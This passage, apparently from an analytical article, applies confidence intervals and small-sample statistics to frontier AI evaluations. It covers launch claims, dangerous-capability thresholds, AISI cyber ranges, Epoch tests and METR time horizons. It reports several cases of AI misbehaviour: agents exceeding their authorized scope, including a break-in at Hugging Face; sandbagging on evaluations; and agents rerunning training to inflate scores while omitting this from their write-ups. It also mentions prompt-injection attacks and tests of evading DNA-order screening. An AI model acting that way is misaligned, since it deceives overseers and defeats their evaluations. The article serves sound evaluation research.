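The same arithmetic can run in reverse, from a lead to the number of tasks that would make it significant. With one run per task, Wang's rule of thumb gives

N ≈ (1.96/δ)² × p(1 − p)

where δ is the lead and p(1 − p) is the average variance of the two models' results. The table applies this to seven published comparisons. In the last three rows, only the gap is available, so the calculation assumes scores near 50%, where the variance is largest.

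| Comparison | Scores or lead (%) | Origin of the figures | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 and 83.4 | Each developer's own | 6,400 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 and 78.7 | Each developer's own | 140 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Frontier-Bench v0.1 | 43.3 and 34.4 | Anthropic's benchmarks | 110 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6 and 65.7 | OpenAI, both models | 170 |
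| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 9-point lead | OpenAI's announcement | 120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, Agents' Last Exam | 5.5-point lead | OpenAI's announcement, nine tasks missing for Fable 5.2 | 320 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, FrontierCode 2.0 | Within 0.5 points | OpenAI's announcement | 38,000 |

The Frontier-Bench scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, and the OSWorld 2.0 scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model. Running each task five times would roughly halve the numbers in the last column, and giving partial credit would usually lower them too. Using unpaired comparisons would double the numbers.

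If the models ran under the same conditions, a benchmark of a few hundred tasks could therefore support most of the leads of 5 to 9 points, but not a lead of 0.9 points. OpenAI uses the FrontierCode comparison to argue instead that Sol is nearly as good as Astra at about a fifth of the cost. That claim needs an equivalence test. With 200 tasks and one run each, the margin of error would be around ±7 points, so the two models could differ substantially even if their scores were identical.

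Which benchmarks a developer chooses to mention also matters. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 beat their predecessors on most evaluations and set new records on several outside benchmarks. Beating a predecessor on most evaluations can be strong evidence of improvement. If two equally good models took 30 independent benchmarks, one of them would win 21 or more only about 4% of the time. A few records are much weaker evidence, because if five equally good models took those 30 benchmarks, each would get the top score on about six.

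Some launch claims don't need a margin of error. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One success proves that a model can do something, but a reader would need the number of attempts to know how often it would succeed on problems of that kind.

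### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and attach safeguards to them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 card, in which OpenAI places both new models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities, so a model can do well on one set and fall short on the other.

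These decisions rest on judgement as well as scores, but a simple rule shows how chance can affect them. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 12 tasks, with one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 60% would solve five or fewer, and be treated as safe, about one time in six. A more cautious developer would compare the threshold with the upper end of the score's confidence interval rather than the score. For 5 out of 12, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 68%, so the test couldn't show that the model's true success rate was below 50%.

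*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several biology tests that are about this small. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. If OpenAI marked the predictions right or wrong and the model got 70% right, the margin of error would be about ±20 points. It would be wider if results from the same academic resembled each other. In another test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A model that succeeded with all three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that failed with all three could have a rate as high as 63%. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory, and they are too small to be treated as much more than that.

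Adding tasks to a test can narrow the margin of error, but it can't fix every weakness. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated (too easy to distinguish strong models) and the targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable and would apply even if the margin of error were tiny, but they leave open whether the model has the capability. A developer who raises such objections should apply them equally to reassuring results on the same test.

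Some risk decisions also depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by stating that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. At launch, Anthropic also advertised Opus 5's lead of almost 10 points over Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench. Both statements can be true, since one is about overall capability and the other about a single benchmark. But the claim that Opus 5 is no more capable is harder to establish than the benchmark lead, for the same reason that near-equality is hard to establish.

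### What zero successes can rule out

Many reassuring results take the form of a zero, meaning that the model never completed a dangerous task or never broke a rule. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero here, as it does for a perfect score. A better approach starts from the chance of seeing no events at all. If each attempt has probability p of producing the event, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

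(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If no event occurs in 10 attempts, the upper bound is 26% (the approximation gives 30%). If none occurs in 100 attempts, the bound is 3%, and if none occurs in 1,000, it is 0.3%.

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model went beyond the authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

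GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% violation rate implies at least 21 attempts, if each counted equally, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 48%. If Astra made at least as many attempts and never broke the rule, its true rate in this test is probably below 13%. With 100 attempts, the bound would be 3%, a difference that matters greatly to someone who plans to run the agent thousands of times. With more than 200 attempts, a single violation would also round to 0%. Even with only 21 attempts each, the improvement is clear, because 10 violations against none would be extremely unlikely by chance.

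The bound is weaker when attempts repeat the same tasks. Suppose the 100 attempts are ten runs of each of ten tasks. If a task always gives the same result, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 26%, as it would be for ten attempts. If all attempts are independent, the bound is 3%. If success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution (a standard model for varying probabilities) with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the bound is about 12%. An evaluator has to assume a value for that correlation, because it can't be estimated when every result is zero.

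SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar result from an independent test. In the benchmark, an agent is asked to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders for dangerous sequences. An early variant of the model, tested with its biological classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. A refusal rate of 2.1% is possible only with at least 47 requests, so if SecureBio repeated the same test, the new variant probably complies with fewer than about 6% of such requests. That bound applies only to requests like these, and it is weaker if many of them were variations on a few tasks.

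Other reassuring figures count events that occurred, but rarely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of that ratio depends much more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. If the flag counts were 20 and 40, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.29 to 0.86. With 200 and 400, it would run from 0.42 to 0.59.

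OpenAI also reports how often a model withstands n attacks in a row, which is the same idea as pass^k. On another test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, such as web pages. If each such attack independently had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of getting through at least once.

All of these bounds describe behaviour under test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on an evaluation undetected when instructed to do so, and Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 may have underperformed on biology evaluations without being prompted to. If a model holds back, zero successes are weak evidence of what it could do, however many attempts there are. OpenAI later added to the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

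### Reporting standards and reasons for brevity

Outside groups have written standards for reporting evaluations. STREAM, from 2025, covers chemical and biological tests in developers' own model reports, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers independent assessments. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1 and reviews its own work against the standard in its full technical report. The review helps readers, but it is not an outside audit of compliance.

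In SecureBio's public summary, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test, although they shared the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. The initial variant's gain over GPT-6 Astra was about 3 points, roughly the same as the spread among the variants. The scores exclude questions that a variant refused, so the variants may have answered slightly different sets. SecureBio sensibly describes the changes as mixed and doesn't claim a distinct step up in biological capability.

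Developers may have good reason to do fewer runs when agent tasks are long or release schedules are short, but neither is a good reason to omit the margin of error or the number of runs. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, so five runs of 100 tasks would take Astra more than 300 hours of agent time. A single full run is still enough to compute a valid margin of error. Time before release can also be short. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after it got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its final report two weeks later. Developers on a tight schedule can still report how many runs they did, since this takes no extra time.

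Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding details, but it justifies withholding only some of them. Published tasks can leak into training data, and some biology tasks would be dangerous to publish. But developers can publish the number of tasks, the number of runs and the standard error without exposing the tasks. OpenAI disclosed that Bio-Probe consists of 21 results from seven academics while keeping the results private. A developer could also publish successes by task under code names, which would allow paired comparisons if rivals used the same codes. For a few highly sensitive tasks, even that might reveal which kinds of attack a model can carry out. In those cases, an outside evaluator could do the comparison and publish only the interval.

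Large gaps often need no formal test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test against an expert baseline of 21.6%, and sampling error could not plausibly explain that gap. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% against GPT-6 Astra's 0%, as long as the claim is only that the newer model did better. Sampling error could plausibly explain a lead of half a point or a point. Whether it could explain a lead of 5.5 points depends on the number of tasks, which a developer could add to the announcement in a few words.

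## Independent evaluations that rest on a few tasks

Some of the longest and most realistic agent tests come from independent evaluators. A single task can take months to build and cost thousands of dollars to run, so an evaluator may have only one or two tasks of a given kind. Repeating a task shows more precisely how often the agent succeeds at it, but not how well the agent would do on other tasks.

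### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Its hardest tests are two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent attacks in many steps. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on systems that control industrial equipment.

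AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an early version of the model. That version was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. It didn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

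The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and suits counts this small. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is 6.7%, the success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 65.2%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

These intervals apply to one network, attacked by one version of a model with a budget of 100 million tokens. Like the margins on Terminal-Bench, they reflect variation between repeated runs. A claim about other networks has a sample size of two. The later version of Mythos Preview completed both networks at least once, and the exact interval for two successes out of two is 16% to 100%. More attempts on the same networks would not narrow that interval, because the sample would still contain only two networks.

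AISI limits its conclusion to what this evidence supports. It writes that the early version is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. Because the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It also draws no strong conclusion from the failure on Cooling Tower, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and its ability on the industrial ones wasn't tested.

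The charts are easier to misread because AISI shades the area between each model's worst and best runs. Like the ranges in the KTH study, the shaded area isn't a confidence interval, and it tends to widen as runs are added. Three older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that, so their shaded areas could narrow at that point only because there are fewer runs.

### Comparing models on ten attempts

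Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics have argued that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the early version of Mythos Preview, while the later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which compares small sets of counts, gives p ≈ 0.37 for the difference between GPT-5.5 and the later version. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later version is better than GPT-5.5, or that the two are equal.

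The same p-value applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI says that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change its estimates, and the results on Cooling Tower add some support. If the early version also made ten attempts there and failed them all, combining the results from both networks gives p ≈ 0.07, which is suggestive evidence of an improvement on them.

AISI also has a larger collection of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. AISI excludes its cyber ranges from these estimates because there are only two. The longer estimates still depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's task suite also has few tasks that long.

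Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. AISI computes its uncertainty bands by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times, but every resample of these six gives a success rate of 100%. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 6 is 54% to 100%, so a substantial share of similar tasks could still be too hard for the model. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include such tasks and lower the estimates.

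An evaluation with many runs may still have few tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on private company code and advertises 640 scored runs, in which eight agents each attempted ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8%, or 31 successes in 80 runs. Treating those runs as independent gives an interval of about ±11 points. If the intraclass correlation between runs on the same task is 0.7, the interval is about ±30 points, using the wider multiplier that ten tasks require.

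### Intervals for small samples

Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue against the textbook formula and recommend Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. For pass-or-fail results, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which has the same effect as adding imaginary successes and failures to the real ones. The uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally plausible, adds one success and one failure.

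The table shows five 95% intervals for 3 successes in 10. The last row uses a sceptical prior that adds one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, which someone might choose if earlier models had nearly always failed.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 2% to 58% |
| Exact | 7% to 65% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 61% |
| Bayesian, sceptical prior | 6% to 40% |

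If the true success rate is 30%, the textbook 95% interval from ten attempts contains it only 84% of the time. The exact interval contains it 99% of the time. It is wider than necessary here because it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. The Wilson interval and the interval from a uniform prior are reasonable compromises and give nearly the same answer.

The sceptical prior lowers the best estimate from 30% to 20% and the upper end of the interval by a third. This is acceptable if the prior rests on good evidence, but half of the information in the result then comes from the prior rather than from the tasks. An evaluator who uses such a prior should publish it with the raw counts, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

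### Partial pooling

When an evaluator has several related tasks with a few runs each, a hierarchical model can combine them. In 2025, AISI researchers released HiBayES, a framework for doing this that they designed for evaluations with few results, even fewer than 20. The model gives each task its own success rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the rates together with the average and spread of that distribution. Estimating them together pulls each task's estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling. The pull is stronger when a task has few runs or when the tasks seem alike.

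HiBayES works with log-odds and can include several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. A simpler version with a beta distribution shows the main idea. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 9 of its 20 attempts on the two networks, or 45%. Let κ be the number of imaginary attempts, all at that average rate, that the model adds to each network. The estimate for a network is then

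(successes + 0.45κ)/(10 + κ)

A large κ means networks hardly differ in difficulty. The last column below gives the range that would contain the success rates on 95% of new networks if the 45% average were exactly right.

| κ | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Range for a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 60% | 30% | No estimate |
| 2 | 57.5% | 32.5% | 2% to 96% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 37.5% | 17% to 75% |
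| Unlimited (full pooling) | 45% | 45% | 45% |

At κ = 10, the interval for The Last Ones is about 31% to 73%, narrower than the exact interval of 26% to 88%. Some of the added precision comes from the results on Cooling Tower and some from assuming that the two networks are alike.

Two networks are too few to test that assumption. The observed counts are only about 2.5 times as likely under κ = 10 as under κ = 2, so the prior for κ largely determines the answer. Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that κ is low. In this model the intraclass correlation is 1/(κ + 1), so the correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 correspond to a κ between 0.25 and 1. An evaluator who used those values would pool very little and could predict almost nothing about a third network.

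HiBayES is most useful when there are about a dozen or more related tasks, each with too few runs to analyse alone. With two tasks, it mainly helps to avoid overstating confidence, since a well-chosen prior produces a very wide range where an interval based only on runs would look precise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar change in November 2026, when the group adopted a Bayesian model for its Capabilities Index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

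### One research problem

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method for training language models that worked as well as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

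Owen and Bye state the budget in GPU-hours, not in independent attempts, and describe the results as the models' best efforts. If a model made several attempts, its typical result would be no better than the one reported, and probably worse.

Sol achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training and excluded improvements that came from rerunning nearly identical training until one run scored better by chance. Both agents had rerun training this way, and their reasoning showed that they knew it would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its own.

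Each percentage is also a ratio of two noisy gains, the agent's and the human's. Suppose the standard error of each gain were a tenth of the human gain. The 95% interval for Sol's 15% would then run from about −5% to 35%. This interval would include Fable 5's 2%, so we couldn't tell which agent was better, but it would stay far below 100%. The finding that both agents fell far short on this problem is therefore much more certain than their ranking.

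A result on one problem is weak evidence about other problems. If a model fails on one problem chosen at random, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of such problems it could solve is 95%. Testing a second model on the same problem still leaves a sample of one problem. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. That may well be true, but this test can provide only a small part of the evidence for it. They describe their results as early and plan to repeat the method.

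The follow-up tests help explain the failure. Newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still scored below it, which suggests that implementing ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. SDPO might also be unusually hard to implement, and only tests on other papers could rule that out.

### Eleven work tasks

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded each output against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A task counts as ready to automate only if an output meets every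 requirement, and none did.

The intervals for the two results have to be calculated differently. The margin on the 65% depends on how much the scores vary between tasks. If the standard deviation were 24 points, as for Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the margin with 11 tasks would be about ±16 points. For the 0 out of 11, the upper 95% bound is 24%, so a leading model might still complete up to about a quarter of such tasks to the required standard.

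That zero also depends on which tasks Epoch AI kept. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If that task isn't among the 11, putting it back would give roughly 1 success in 12, with an exact interval of 0.2% to 38%. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for tracking what remains difficult, but the success rate on the remaining tasks then can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

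Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean automation is two thirds complete. The requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. Even if all requirements were equally hard and independent, a model that met 95% of them would complete only 36% of tasks with 20 requirements each.

Epoch AI published a second report on 17 November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Possible grading mistakes are the only source of error in this result for the tasks tested. Applying it to office work in general has the same weakness as in the first report, and the further weakness that one small organisation supplied all the tasks.

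### What one success proves

Evaluators who use few tasks can reasonably reply that they are testing whether an agent can do something at all, not estimating how often it succeeds. AISI needed only one completed attack to show that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network without human help, and failures on other networks, however many, would not disprove it.

For security, the most important fact may be that an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Even at 7%, the lower bound of the exact confidence interval, the chance would be about 50%. These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is true on AISI's ranges but often false on a defended network, where the first failure might alert someone.

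The defence is weaker when success means beating a baseline score than when it means taking over a network, because a training method can beat a baseline by luck. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five research tasks and three runs at each. The agent improved on the baseline in one of the 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the human solution from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted. If a useless method had a 5% chance of beating the baseline in any one run, there would be a 54% chance of at least one such result in 15 runs. Beating a strong human solution by luck is less likely, but repeating the evaluation of that method would be an easy way to check.

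*ResearchGym* concludes that agents can occasionally reach the state of the art but do so unreliably. The one success, if genuine, establishes that they can reach it, but how often they do is far less certain. Even if the runs are treated as independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 15 runs is 0.2% to 32%. For 1 task in 5, it is 0.5% to 72%.

Failures are even harder to interpret, because a model may succeed too rarely for a short test to detect the capability. A model that could complete Cooling Tower one time in five would fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. The token budget matters too, since AISI found that performance on its ranges was still improving at 100 million tokens. A developer or government that needs to know a model *can't* do something therefore has to run more tasks, with many more attempts and larger budgets, than one trying to show that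 it can.

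## How METR builds the interval around a time horizon

METR's time horizons are among the few widely quoted agent results whose published intervals account for the choice of tasks. Those intervals became very wide in early 2026, as METR's longest tasks became too easy for the strongest models.

A time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

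### From task results to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When a task has no reliable human times, experts supply the length. This was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current public data, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

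Each agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task's grader gives a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

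Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is exactly 50%. For any other success rate q, the horizon is

h_q = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. It would complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

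Some tasks belong to families, groups of similar tasks on which an agent tends to do equally well or badly. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much.

Nguyen and Fithian define what this procedure estimates in terms of a large hypothetical pool of tasks like METR's. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's average success on all tasks of that length in the pool crosses 50%. In the terms used for benchmark scores, this is a claim about generalized accuracy, so its margin of error has to account for chance in which tasks METR collected.

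### Families, tasks and runs

Standard software for logistic regression also reports a standard error, but the usual formula treats every run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", but say it doesn't necessarily make the curve wrong.

METR instead uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by redrawing the real one at three levels. The current suite has 79 families, so one round would go as follows:

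1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79, with replacement. About 37% of families are left out, and others appear twice or more.
2. Within each chosen family, redraw its tasks in the same way.
3. For each chosen task, redraw the agent's runs.
4. Fit the curve to the new data and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval.

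A run-based interval would skip the first two steps and so miss large differences between tasks, as METR's results for GPT-5 show. GPT-5 has a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, never succeeds on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the agent passes the mixed tasks half the time. The variance between tasks, B, is then 0.167 and the variance within tasks, W, is 0.083, so the intraclass correlation is about two thirds. Averaging six runs reduces the within-task variance to 0.014. Near the horizon, an interval for the success rate based on resampling both tasks and runs would be about 3.6 times as wide as one based on resampling only runs. Resampling whole task families usually widens the interval further.

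An agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them may be higher or lower. Someone with a particular task would learn more from running the agent on it a few times than from the average.

The bootstrap slightly overstates the noise, because the agent's average on each task already includes luck from six runs and redrawing those runs adds more. In the GPT-5 example, this makes the interval about 3% too wide.

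### When the long tasks run out

Tasks that an agent nearly always passes help little in locating its horizon. In a logistic fit, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing it, so it is largest when p is 50%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critical post from April 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes. Even if the logistic curve is exactly right, those 82 tasks provide about as much information on the horizon as six tasks with a 50% success rate.

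In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares METR's published estimates from the old and new suites. Each interval's relative width is its upper end divided by its lower end.

| Model | Old suite, minutes (95% interval) | Upper ÷ lower | TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Upper ÷ lower |
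|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 3.4 | 121 (74 to 201) | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 3.3 | 101 (58 to 170) | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 4.0 | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 4.7 |

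The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed the most by far, with its upper end falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for GPT-5 is no narrower relative to its estimate, probably because the estimate rose to lengths where tasks are scarcer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in the old suite. The lengths of the other tasks are estimates, which the bootstrap treats as exact.

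METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. One miss among six models would be unremarkable if the two suites were independent, but they share most of their tasks, so the estimates should agree more closely than that. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for this change because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

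In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the benchmark "nearly saturated". Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The data set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten sometimes, and never solved the other five.

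Those counts roughly explain the lower end of the interval. Suppose the 19 tasks behave like 12-hour tasks, the agent passes half of its runs on them, and it has a 50% chance of passing any run of the ten mixed tasks. With six runs per task, its average success rate has a standard error of about 8.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 33% to 67%. With β at 0.6, that range corresponds to horizons of about 5.4 to 27 hours. The lower figure is very close to METR's, but the upper one is far below it.

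The difference probably comes from the slope. When a redraw leaves out difficult tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, where few results determine its steepness. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same 67% would put the horizon at about 60 hours. When a redraw leaves out easy tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length for which METR has plenty of tasks, so the lower end moves much less. More runs would hardly narrow the interval, because luck in individual runs accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in this example.

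In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. If an agent solved all five, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would be 48% to 100%, so even a perfect result would barely show that its horizon was above 16 hours. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

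The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make the measurement better. If an agent passes nearly all the longest tasks, most redraws contain the same successes and produce similar curves. The UK AI Security Institute's six long cyber tasks had the same problem.

### Comparing two models' horizons

Each published interval describes one model on its own. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers every model's horizon. They found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation between models of about 0.73. Two intervals can therefore overlap for most of their length even when one model is clearly better.

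For some comparisons, METR has a better test than comparing two models' intervals. In 2025, it reported that xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 in about three quarters of bootstrap samples. That is weak evidence that Grok 4's horizon is longer, but stronger than the separate intervals provide. METR's estimates on the old suite were 109 minutes (48 to 235) for Grok 4 and 94 minutes (48 to 165) for o3. If the errors in these estimates were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, Grok 4 would have the longer horizon in only about 61% of samples. Reaching three quarters requires a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the errors.

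The same calculation works for the TH1.1 estimates. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and o3 overlap between 170 and 201 minutes, but the difference between the two horizons is significant even if the errors are independent (p ≈ 0.03). For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, p is about 0.44 if the errors are independent, 0.08 if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.015 if it is 0.9. Readers can't work out the correlation from the two intervals alone, so METR would help them by publishing the interval for the ratio of two horizons.

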